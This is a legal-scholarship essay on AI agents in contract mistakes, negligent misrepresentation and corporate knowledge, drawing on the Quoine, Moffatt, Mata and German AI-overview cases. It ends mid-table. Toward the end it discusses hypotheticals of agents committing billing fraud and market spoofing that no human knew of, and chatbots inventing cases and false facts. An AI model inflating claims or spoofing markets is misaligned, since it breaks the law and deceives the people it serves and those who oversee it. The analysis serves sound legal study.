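Boonen passed this test. He had already lowered the fallback price twice, and his main concern was to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions. He had not thought in any detail about who might accept that price, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. At 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email came too late to show what he knew at the relevant time, and thought it would have been an odd message to send if he had set a trap.

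Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the email showed why the trades should not stand. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded. Any such trader would have recognised a fundamental error, as B2C2 did as soon as it looked. He wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He objected that, on the majority's approach, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen that night's events or had believed that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake.

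The majority answered that the traders had chosen a system with no final human check, and that a court should not add one afterwards. This view has some merit because, as the Singapore International Commercial Court pointed out, market makers manage their exposure across several exchanges minute by minute and need to know that a completed trade will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges. Lord Mance would have protected outsiders who bought in good faith, since equity can refuse to cancel a contract once others have acquired rights. His approach seems fairer when a trade is made at 250 times the market price, but it gives traders less guidance when the price is two or three times the market's.

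### Whose belief counts when nobody wrote the rule?

The majority's method works best when an investigator can find the person who chose the price. Suppose instead that the merchant's sales agent offers oak for a hundredth of its value and the building firm's agent accepts. No programmer wrote a rule for accepting underpriced oak. The developer that trained the agent's model on vast amounts of text has never heard of either company. The building firm told its agent to get good prices, and a clerk asked it for beams. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

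Examining what the developer believed during training would usually be pointless, because the developer knew nothing about the deal. But the Singapore Court of Appeal also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" up to the moment of the contract, and that part of its rule works well for agents. If a firm's staff noticed in March that their agent kept profiting from pricing errors, and left it running in April hoping for more, a court could hold that knowledge against the firm without having to find anyone who programmed the behaviour.

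The rule works less well when only the agent had the information. Boonen's software could not recognise a mistake. A language-model agent can compare the offer with last month's price list, write that the price is probably a typing error, and accept the offer a second later. If nobody at the firm saw this until morning, and nobody had expected anything like it, the majority's approach would probably let the firm keep the oak, even though a human buyer who had the same thought would lose it. The rules of imputation might remove this difference by treating the agent's information as the firm's. Lord Mance's approach doesn't need them, since a reasonable trader would have recognised the error whatever produced the agent's behaviour.

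A court may also first have to decide whether the firm agreed to anything. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, a law-firm analysis, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. If courts accepted this, users could escape bad bargains by giving vaguer instructions.

The United Nations' trade-law commission has published a model law, with a guide for legislators, that expressly covers *non-deterministic* systems, whose output nobody can predict exactly (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind based on the system's design and the circumstances in which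 somebody put it into operation, but they dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, comes closer to addressing the problem. It stops one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other did not expect it. On its face, this would help the merchant who sold oak for $480.

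The firm might reply that agents are widely known to behave strangely. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to the companies that deploy them. Their argument concerns liability for harm, but it would leave Article 8 with little effect if courts applied it to contracts. The UNCITRAL guide supports a narrower reading, because it ties the inquiry to the particular action and its circumstances. The merchant could foresee that its agent would sometimes err without expecting it to sell oak at 1% of its value. It is harder to decide what the firm "could reasonably be expected to have known" at two in the morning, when only its software was running. The guide does not explain this, so judges could still divide as they did in Singapore.

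Companies can settle some of this by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- an action outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected;
- an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user gave the system.

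If the contract and the agent's settings both permitted any sale above $400, the $480 sale may count as unexpected only under the second definition. The terms are a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the UN model law or use softer measures, such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

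### The evidence each kind of mistake needs

| Kind of mistake | Whose belief, and when | Chance to correct it | What the other side knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence to a crime of knowledge | The defendant's, at the time of the act | Helps show whether the belief was sincere | Not part of the defence |
| Defence to a crime of negligence | The defendant's, at the time of the act | Central, because the mistake must be reasonable | Not part of the defence |
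| Mutual mistake in contract | Both parties', when they made the contract | May affect who bears the risk | Both sides must have shared the error |
| Unilateral mistake in contract | The mistaken party's, when it made the contract | May affect who bears the risk | Essential in Singapore; one of several routes under the Restatement |
| Individual's error with another party's electronic agent (UETA) | The individual's, at the time of the error | Central, because the agent must have offered none | Not required |

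To undo the oak sale, the merchant would first have to show what its agent treated as the price and why. The best evidence would be the price list exactly as the agent received it, with the misplaced decimal point, and a record of when the agent loaded it. The merchant would also want to show who could have caught the error, such as an employee who received price alerts, and whether any alert arrived before the firm accepted. If the merchant had ignored an alert for a week, it would have a harder time arguing that the firm should bear the loss.

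None of this would prove that the firm knew. That evidence would be in the firm's own files: its agent's price comparisons, its instructions to the agent, and any employee messages about earlier bargains of the same kind. In Singapore, the judges could rely on Boonen's testimony about why he chose one number. A firm whose agent learned its behaviour has no such number to explain, so a court would need dated copies of the agent's instructions and settings, the model version, and a record of what staff had seen the agent do before that night.

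## When is it reasonable to rely on an agent, or for an agent to rely on a source?

A manager who reads "new bank details confirmed" on the payment agent's screen and approves the transfer is relying on the agent. The agent, in turn, is relying on its own three-week-old note, which was based on a thief's email. A court would judge the two separately, because the manager may have had good reason to trust a report that the agent had no good basis for making.

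### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

Someone who loses money by acting on false information can sometimes recover it from whoever carelessly supplied the information. American lawyers call this claim *negligent misrepresentation*. Its standard statement is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. As an Arizona legal guide, *Negligent Misrepresentation*, sets it out, the claimant has to show that:

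- the defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, profession or employment, or in a deal in which it had a financial interest;
- it did so to guide others in their business transactions;
- it failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information;
- the claimant justifiably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

A supplier of information is generally liable only to the people it meant to guide, or to a limited group it knew the information would reach. A building firm that bought an agent to pay its vendors easily falls within those limits. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it had no particular group in mind, much as auditors do when a stranger sues them over a company's accounts.

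*Justifiable reliance* means acting on information when the law considers it reasonable to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed it in *Field v. Mans* (1995), a bankruptcy case about fraud. A buyer may believe a seller who says that a piece of land has no mortgage on it, even if the buyer could check the register of deeds across the street. But a buyer who inspects a horse described as sound cannot justifiably rely on that description if the horse has only one eye. The buyer's experience also matters, since a horse dealer should notice lameness that a first-time buyer would miss. The standard is stricter for negligence claims than for fraud claims. Under the Restatement, a claimant who relied on the information carelessly recovers nothing, although some states now only reduce the damages.

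A warning can make a problem as obvious as a horse's missing eye, provided the person saw the warning and could act on it. "This account failed a name check" gives the manager a reason to call and verify the account. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is less useful because it doesn't identify which output to check.

### A customer who trusted a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

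In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied a Canadian version of the same tort and ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

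The tribunal reasoned convincingly about Moffatt's reliance but gave little support for its finding that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal did not identify any precaution that the airline had omitted. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. A company that could show regular testing and a low error rate would have a much stronger defence against a claim of negligence.

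A higher court has since dealt with a similar chatbot, which falsely credited the two managing directors of Aesthetify, a German beauty-treatment company, with specialist medical qualifications. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the chatbot's answers to the company as its own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes this ruling and *Moffatt* as signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website. But a consumer association brought the Hamm case under competition law to stop the false claims, so the ruling gives little guidance on when a patient could justifiably rely on such an answer. The judgment was not final as of June, and the Federal Court of Justice could still hear an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.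 v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### Is it enough that users can check?

Google tried a more sophisticated version of Air Canada's argument before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, and lost on 28 May. Two related publishing companies complained about the AI-written overviews above Google's search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected them with those companies, and the first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

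Google argued that sensible users see the links, can check them, and know that they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this principle when people read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense on its own and did not indicate that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

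The claimants in Munich were the companies that the overview described. They won an interim injunction, which did not require them to prove fault. Nobody claimed to have lost money by believing the overview. The court's account of how ordinary people read these answers would still help a user who did lose money, but less so if that user had made a large investment based on one overview.

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the same kind of user. A perfume distributor objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results, even without an express reference to the source text. The legal issue was different because trade mark law required the court to ask whether users would connect the search engine with the perfumes. The case also did not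 depend on a claim that was missing from all the sources.

Commentators disagree about which court was right. In its comparison *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker considers the Berlin approach arguably more realistic. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the Munich position but does not discuss the Berlin ruling. Schneier, a security expert, argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company should be as liable for errors by AI as it would be for errors by human writers.

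Google was set to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). It told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That reply is weak in this case because none of the linked pages contained the false connection between the companies.

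### A professional's duty to question advice

Lawyers get less sympathy than airline passengers, because checking sources is part of their job. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), from the United States District Court, S.D. New York. Roberto Mata sued Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases about a time limit, but his firm's research service gave him little access to them, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side and then to supply cases, and it invented them.

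Schwartz looked for one of these cases, *Varghese*, and could not find it, but cited it anyway. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, a lawyer who files a court document certifies a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* found bad faith rather than mere carelessness, largely because of what the two lawyers did after their citations were questioned. The airline's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Neither he nor Schwartz admitted the truth until 25 May. Schwartz said he could not imagine that ChatGPT would invent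 cases, but that became harder to believe with each failed search. The judge wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the two lawyers had admitted the truth early.

In February 2025, a federal court in Wyoming distinguished *Mata* in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, where the lawyers had also cited invented cases but withdrew their filing and admitted the mistake. Neither ruling decided a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but both show how a professional's duty to check grows as contrary evidence emerges.

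Yao describes a more general duty to "cross-examine" expert advice. A doctor who uses a radiologist's report, for example, must exercise independent judgment, catch obvious errors and ask about anything unclear or outside the radiologist's competence. The doctor can do this only if the radiologist is open about how certain the reading is. If the radiologist presents a guess as fact, the radiologist bears more of the blame.

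Yao therefore proposes that agents show *epistemic metadata*, meaning information about how well supported an answer is, including its sources, how uncertain it is, and whether the model had little training data on the subject. If a legal research tool presents invented cases as if it had retrieved them, without this metadata, its developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the tool labels the cases as unverified, with a warning to check a legal database, a lawyer who ignores the warning is primarily to blame. Yao compares this to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient as well.

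*Mata* also shows which metadata would be useful. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. A confidence score from the same model could have been just as wrong. A link to the judgment would have been more useful, because a lawyer who followed it and found nothing would have had reason to doubt the case. Confidence scores are useful only if somebody has tested them, for instance by checking that about 90% of the citations marked "90% certain" exist. Better metadata might not have stopped Schwartz, though, since he cited the case even after failing to find it.

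### The problem with routine warnings

A company can easily turn Yao's proposal into a disclaimer. It can put "AI-generated, please verify" under every answer, and when nobody verifies and something goes wrong, it can point to the disclaimer. The person who clicked "approve" then gets the blame, despite having learned nothing useful from it.

Suppose the building firm's agent prepares 400 payments a month, of which two are fraudulent. If all 400 carry the same warning, a payment with a warning has a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, which is what the manager would have assumed without the warning. If the agent instead flags ten payments, including both fraudulent ones, a flagged payment has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, and the manager can make ten phone calls but is not going to make 400.

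This objection is very strong against blanket disclaimers but much weaker against specific metadata. A manager who reads "Source: email from an address not previously used by this supplier; name check failed" knows what is wrong and what to do about it. Yao recognises part of the problem, noting that a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting for a long time.

Courts could discourage blanket disclaimers by asking how often a warning appeared and what users could realistically do in response. A warning on every screen should do little to excuse the company that wrote it. Professionals are a partial exception because they have a duty to check even without a warning, so a lawyer who cites cases in a filing without reading them can't blame a badly written disclaimer.

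### An agent relying on a document, a tool or another agent

Whether an agent should have acted on a source depends on how reliable the source was, how old it was, what contradicted it, how cheaply the agent could have checked it, and how much was at stake. American negligence law has a well-known formula for combining such considerations. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

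*B* < *P* × *L*

The first three considerations affect *P*, the cost of a check is *B*, and the amount at stake is *L*. Suppose phoning a supplier costs the building firm $10 in staff time, and 2% of emails announcing new bank details are fraudulent. Without a call, the expected loss on a $48,000 payment is 0.02 × $48,000, or $960, so the firm should make the call.

The bank's name check changes the probability of fraud. Suppose it returns "no match" for 80% of fraudulent accounts and, because of spelling differences, for 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 emails announcing new details, 20 would be fraudulent. Of those, 16 would fail the check, as would 49 of the 980 honest ones, so about 25% (16 of 65) of the emails that fail the check would be fraudulent. The table compares several payments, assuming that a call always exposes a fraud and that stolen money cannot be recovered.

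| Payment | Chance of fraud | Amount | Expected loss | Is a $10 call worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing details, unchanged | 0.002% | $48,000 | $0.96 | No |
| New details, name check passed | 0.43% | $48,000 | About $205 | Yes |
| New details, name check failed | 25% | $48,000 | About $11,800 | Yes |
| New details, name check passed | 0.43% | $500 | About $2 | No |

These figures are invented, and judges rarely have real ones, but the exact figures hardly matter here. Even if only one in a thousand such emails were fraudulent, the expected loss after a failed name check would be about $760, which is 76 times the cost of the call. The formula is less helpful when the expected loss is close to the cost of the precaution, or when the loss is an injury that is hard to price. The court should also use the probability that a reasonable firm would have estimated beforehand, since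 fraud tends to look obvious afterwards.

The formula also explains why the firm looks innocent if an intruder secretly altered its supplier database. The agent took the number from a normally reliable record, nothing contradicted it, and phoning every supplier before every payment would have cost far more than it saved. The agent's saved note deserves less trust because it was based on a single old email and the failed name check contradicted it.

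A check is worth making only if it is independent of the source. Phoning the number in the thief's email would be useless, as was asking ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real. The same problem arises when agents rely on each other. If the building firm's agent asks three other agents whether a new supplier is honest, and all three have read the same mistaken search overview, the firm has only one source.

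Some checks cost so little that an agent will rarely have an excuse for skipping them. LG München I thought that Google could at least have compared its overview with the pages it was based on. An agent about to cancel a timber order because it read in an overview that the merchant is a fraudster could make the same comparison for pennies. Schneier cites tests from early 2026 in which about 10% of Google's overviews contained mistakes. That error rate is tolerable for choosing a film but far too high for accusing a supplier of fraud.

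### Whose negligence is it?

Since the agent cannot be sued, a court has to decide which person or company should answer for its unreasonable reliance. It can apply the objective standard and ask whether a reasonable firm would have set up its agent in the same way. Or it can treat the agent's conduct as the firm's own, as the Hamm court did with the chatbot, and ask whether a reasonable clerk with the same information would have paid. The answers will usually agree, but if the firm tested its agent thoroughly, set sensible limits, and then suffered a failure that nobody could have expected, it might escape liability under the first approach but not the second. The second seems fairer to outsiders, who had no say in the choice of agent or its limits.

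Blame shifts towards the developer if its software discarded the bank's "no match" reply, and towards the firm if it switched off a confirmation step to save time. Yao's test for finding where an agent departed from its task can help show who controlled that step.

The source may be liable as well. Suppose the bank's checking service had carelessly returned "match" for the thief's account. The firm might claim against the bank under section 552, but because nobody at the firm saw the reply, it would have to argue that its agent's reliance counts as its own. That argument seems sensible if the bank sells the service for use by software, although a court might reject it or enforce a disclaimer in the bank's contract.

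### The evidence for each direction

When a person relied on an agent, the most useful evidence is a record of the exact screen they saw. Besides the answer's wording, the court needs to know where any warning or link appeared and whether the person had to scroll or click to reach it. Google's overviews had a three-dot symbol that opened a box with more information about the source. A lawyer could call that information a disclosure, but a log of the answer's text would not show that users had to open the box to see it.

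Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and the publishers in Munich produced emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a whole page of results. Such copies matter because the original may be impossible to recreate. LG Berlin II noted that the AI writes a new answer for every search, so repeating a search may produce different text. The overview in the Munich case had also changed by the time the court ruled.

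The record also needs a date and time. Schwartz submitted undated screenshots of ChatGPT output stating that the cases it had supplied were real. He first presented them as the reason he had trusted ChatGPT, but later said he had asked whether the cases were real only after he became suspicious. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. Dated screenshots would have left less room for dispute about when he asked. His saved prompts were more useful because they showed that he had asked ChatGPT to argue for a conclusion before asking it for cases.

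The court also needs evidence of who was using the agent, their training, what they already knew about its errors, any contrary information they had received, and how often they had seen the same warning. Repetition matters because a manager who approved 400 identical warnings last month probably did not read the next one.

When an agent relied on a source, an investigator needs the source as the agent received it, with its date and origin, and the full result of every check. A screenshot is not enough. The investigator also needs to know what contrary information the agent could have reached and which further checks its tools and permissions allowed. For the timber payment, the investigator needs the thief's email, the saved note, the "no match" reply, and the payment policy as it stood that night.

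The formula also requires evidence from outside the run. The firm's files may show how many suppliers changed their bank details last year, how many of those changes were fraudulent, how often the name check was wrong, and what a phone call cost. Without such figures, each side's expert can choose the probability that suits their client.

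## When does a company know what its agent knew?

A company has no mind, so courts usually decide what it knew by asking what its people knew. That approach runs into trouble with the timber payment, because the bank's "no match" reply arrived at night and went into the agent's log, where no employee read it. The merchant will say that the building firm knew the name check had failed, and the firm will truthfully reply that nobody who works there knew.

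### Knowledge that comes from employees

*Imputation* is the legal rule that treats one person's knowledge as another's, such as an employee's as the company's. The U.S. Supreme Court approved it for corporate crimes in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad. Under the usual version, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company knows whatever any one employee, however junior, knows, if the employee was doing their job and meant to benefit the company. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) explains that courts have relaxed both conditions. Employees can count as doing their jobs even when they disobey explicit instructions, and a secondary or hypothetical wish to help the company may be enough. If a night clerk had read the "no match" reply and let the payment through, the firm would have known about the reply, whatever its policy required.

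Companies' main defense is the *adverse-interest exception*. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the law does not impute a representative's knowledge to a company if the representative is acting against it, solely for their own or someone else's purposes. For example, a manager who splits stolen money with a thief will not tell the firm about the theft. But the exception does not apply if an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith needs protection, or if the company knowingly keeps the benefit. The merchant might therefore be able to hold the manager's knowledge against the firm, even though the manager was also stealing from the firm.

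Some laws treat a company as knowing only what its senior people know. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (2018), a summary of Diamantis's work, calls this the control test, and the Model Penal Code contains a version of it. The test keeps companies from having to answer for every clerk, but it also lets many companies escape liability, because executives often know the least about the daily operations where crimes tend to happen.

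### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows everything relevant. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques, each for less than that amount, and the bank did not file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one facet of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank, although no employee was convicted. The bank argued on appeal that the instruction made it a criminal for having poor internal communications, but the First Circuit upheld the conviction.

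Lawyers call this the *collective knowledge* doctrine, and they disagree about how widely courts accept it. Diamantis reports that most federal appeals courts are unfriendly to it. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, reports that most have adopted it but rarely apply it. Elliott adds that some of the bank's tellers probably knew they were breaking the rules, which would make the case a weaker precedent for convicting a company when no employee knew.

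Diamantis uses loose change to explain what is wrong with the doctrine. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94.

Suppose that two tellers at different branches each give the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report withdrawals totalling more than $10,000. Pooling their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but somebody still has to notice that the customer is the same person, add the withdrawals and compare the total with the limit. Diamantis argues that the First Circuit described a rule that pools facts but applied one that also treats the company as knowing every conclusion that follows from them, a standard no person or company could meet.

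Diamantis proposes that courts consider two things before attributing a conclusion to a company. *Effort* is what it would cost the company to run a system that put a suitable employee in a position to know. *Obviousness* is the extent to which similar companies gather and process the same information. The lower the effort and the greater the obviousness, the more willing a court should be to find that the company knew.

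This suits companies that use agents, because software can make many comparisons with very little effort. But it has two weaknesses. First, if no building firm reads its agents' warnings, a firm's ignorance looks normal, and only the little effort that reading them would have taken counts against it. Second, Diamantis criticises collective knowledge for treating carelessness as knowledge, yet most people would call a company careless if it could easily have found something out but never tried. Elliott would instead ask whether the company's control systems could take in the information that the law required. The bank's could not, because they reacted only to single transactions above $10,000.

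### The split over securities fraud

American appeals courts openly disagree about how to decide what a company knew in securities fraud cases. Investors who sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act must show that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless about it. Erickson's *Structural Scienter* (2024) sorts the courts into three groups.

| Approach | Federal appeals courts | Whose state of mind counts |
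|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior, with variations | Fourth, Fifth, Seventh, Eleventh | Usually someone who made, approved or supplied information for the statement |
| Collective scienter | Second and Ninth have left it open but not relied on it | Several employees', taken together |
| High managerial agents | Sixth | People involved in the statement, and senior managers who tolerated it |

Several other courts, including the Third Circuit, have declined to choose. Erickson thinks the courts that have taken a position are moving towards the senior-manager approach. The Fourth and Seventh Circuits also let investors begin a case without identifying the person who knew. This helps investors considerably, because most cases that survive the first challenge end in a settlement.

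The Seventh Circuit illustrated its approach with an imaginary announcement by General Motors that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. A court could infer that somebody senior knew the claim was false, since senior people must have approved the announcement. The inference is weaker if an AI agent compiled the figures and drafted the announcement, because the people who approved it might have trusted the agent.

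Suppose the building firm sells shares to the public, and its finance chief tells investors that no payment has failed a bank check this year. The claim came from the agent's summary, but the log contains 40 failures. The Fifth Circuit looks at the state of mind of officials who supply information for a statement, and the agent is not an official. The investors would probably lose there unless the finance chief or another official involved knew about the failures or was reckless about them. In the Sixth Circuit, they might win if another senior manager had seen the log and let the statement stand.

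Erickson argues that courts should also look for scienter in how a company is organised. They would examine who has to report what, how employees can raise suspicions, who supervises them, and how the company responds to fraud. A grossly deficient structure could support an inference that the company meant to deceive. A sound structure would count against imputing to the company the knowledge of an employee who got round it. The company could defend an apparently bad structure by giving a legitimate business reason for it. Erickson borrows from the federal sentencing guidelines, which can reduce a convicted company's fine by up to 95%, partly for having an effective compliance programme.

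Erickson answers the objection that a structure cannot intend anything by arguing that senior people choose the structure deliberately. They do, but not necessarily to deceive anyone. A finance chief who stops paying someone to monitor alerts acts deliberately, and perhaps foolishly, but may have no idea that this will hide false figures. The Sixth Circuit declined to look for scienter in "the corporation itself", which it considered highly theoretical. Erickson's proposal is most convincing when managers knew that the structure was hiding problems and kept it.

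### Can an AI agent be the one who knew?

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) describes two crimes that no human at the company knew about. In one, a struggling hospital tells an agent to bill the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts using billing codes that inflate the claims. In the other, a trading firm's agent has learned from a copy of federal law that predates the express ban on *spoofing*, which means manipulating the market by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively.

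The people at the hospital and the trading firm were careless at worst, which is not enough for these felonies. Peterson and Nolette doubt that prosecutors could convict the companies either. They quote an appeals court's statement that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and software does not have intent in the ordinary legal sense. Even if a court attributed intent to the agent, the agent's decision-making might be too opaque for anyone to prove what it intended. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* gives them some support, since its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument has no knowledge to impute to a company.

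One reply is that the agent may be part of the company's own mind, so it need not be an employee. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) builds on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a notebook can function as part of a person's memory. On this view, a company's databases and algorithms are part of how it thinks. The comparison works well if employees routinely ask the agent what is in the company's files and act on the answers, but less well for the "no match" reply, since nobody at the firm consulted the log.

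Another reply draws on Gervais and Nay's argument for ascribing intent to an agent's conduct. Knowledge should be easier to ascribe than intent, because a court needs to establish only what information the agent had and how it used that information. If the hospital's log contains the correct billing code, a calculation of the shortfall and then a more expensive code, the model's opacity matters much less. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court to attribute the agent's knowledge to the hospital.

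Peterson and Nolette's examples also become less persuasive as time passes. If the hospital's receipts rise by a third while it treats the same number of patients, somebody in the finance office is likely to notice. A manager who suspects fraud and deliberately avoids looking into it may be wilfully blind. But the agent submitted the first false claims before anyone could have noticed. For those, Peterson and Nolette seem right that a crime requiring knowledge would be very hard to prove under existing law.

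They expect enforcers to rely more on civil claims in the meantime. Legislatures could also make negligence enough for some crimes, or require no mental state at all. Under federal food and drug law, courts can already convict officers in responsible positions of misdemeanours without proof that they knew of the violation.

### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier proposes to measure corporate knowledge by how quickly and reliably a company can establish a fact. The measure starts with a particular proposition, such as "the merchant's new account failed the bank's name check", and a procedure for finding out whether it is true. It then uses these quantities:

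- *T* is the average time the procedure takes.
- *τ* is a reference time for the context. A procedure that takes exactly this long gets half marks for speed.
- *r* is the retrieval error rate, which covers missing the right document or finding a wrong one.
- *g* is the generation error rate, meaning how often a model invents or misstates something.
- *v* is the verification error rate, meaning how often the final check accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

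If the errors are independent, the total error rate *E* and the procedure's score *s* are:

*E* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

*s* = (1 − *E*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*)

The company's score for the proposition is the highest score from any procedure available to the company. If that score reaches a threshold, *θ*, the company counts as knowing the proposition. Perrier also defines a company-wide index, the weighted share of legally important facts whose scores reach their thresholds.

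Suppose the building firm can search its agent's log in 2 seconds, with error rates of 5% for retrieval, 2% for generation and 3% for verification. The total error rate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97), or about 9.7%. With a reference time of 10 seconds, the score is 0.903 ÷ (1 + 2/10), or about 0.75. A clerk who reads the log by hand takes 20 minutes and makes mistakes 1% of the time, which gives a score of 0.99 ÷ (1 + 1,200/10), or about 0.008. The firm's score is the higher of the two, so at a threshold of 0.7 the firm knows that the check failed.

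The result depends heavily on the reference time. With a reference time of 1 second, the search scores only 0.30 and the firm does not count as knowing. If the reference time is an hour, the firm counts as knowing even without search software, because the clerk's method scores 0.74. Perrier suggests that regulatory guidance could help set the thresholds, but no court has adopted either number.

Perrier tried the formula on two imaginary companies with the same 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company searched by keyword and the other used an AI system that searched by meaning. The AI system scored about 0.83 on all four test questions. The keyword search missed the relevant documents on two questions. On the other two, it found everything it needed in about six seconds but scored 0.63 and 0.62, below the threshold of 0.7, so the formula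 treats the company as not knowing the right answers it found. Perrier calls this a toy model, and the times were simulated, but a court would need a much better reason to use that threshold.

For use in court, Perrier would replace each measured error rate with a cautious upper estimate. A search that made no mistakes in 100 tests would enter the formula with an error rate of about 12%, at 95% confidence. This precaution is sensible and would reward companies for testing their systems more thoroughly.

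The formula leaves out much of what matters in law, including whether anyone asked the question, who received the answer, and whether that person could have stopped the payment. Perrier adds some of this afterwards by distinguishing actual knowledge, where the company has run the procedure, from constructive knowledge, where it only could have. Wilful blindness depends even more on facts outside the formula. In Perrier's example, a regulator warns a financial firm about suspicious transactions, and a senior manager tells staff not to run new searches until the next audit. The warning and the order are the important evidence, though the order is harder to excuse because searching would have taken little effort.

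A low score also does not mean that a proposition is false, although Perrier treats it that way in an example about a medical device. If a reliable monitor finds that the device fails too often, the monitor should score highly because it reported the problem quickly and accurately.

### One unread warning under each approach

Suppose the bank's reply reached the agent at 2.10 a.m. The agent saved it to the log, sent an alert to a shared mailbox, and paid the thief a minute later. The mailbox had belonged to an employee who left in June, and nobody had opened it since.

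| Approach | Did the firm know that the name check had failed? |
|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | No, because no employee knew |
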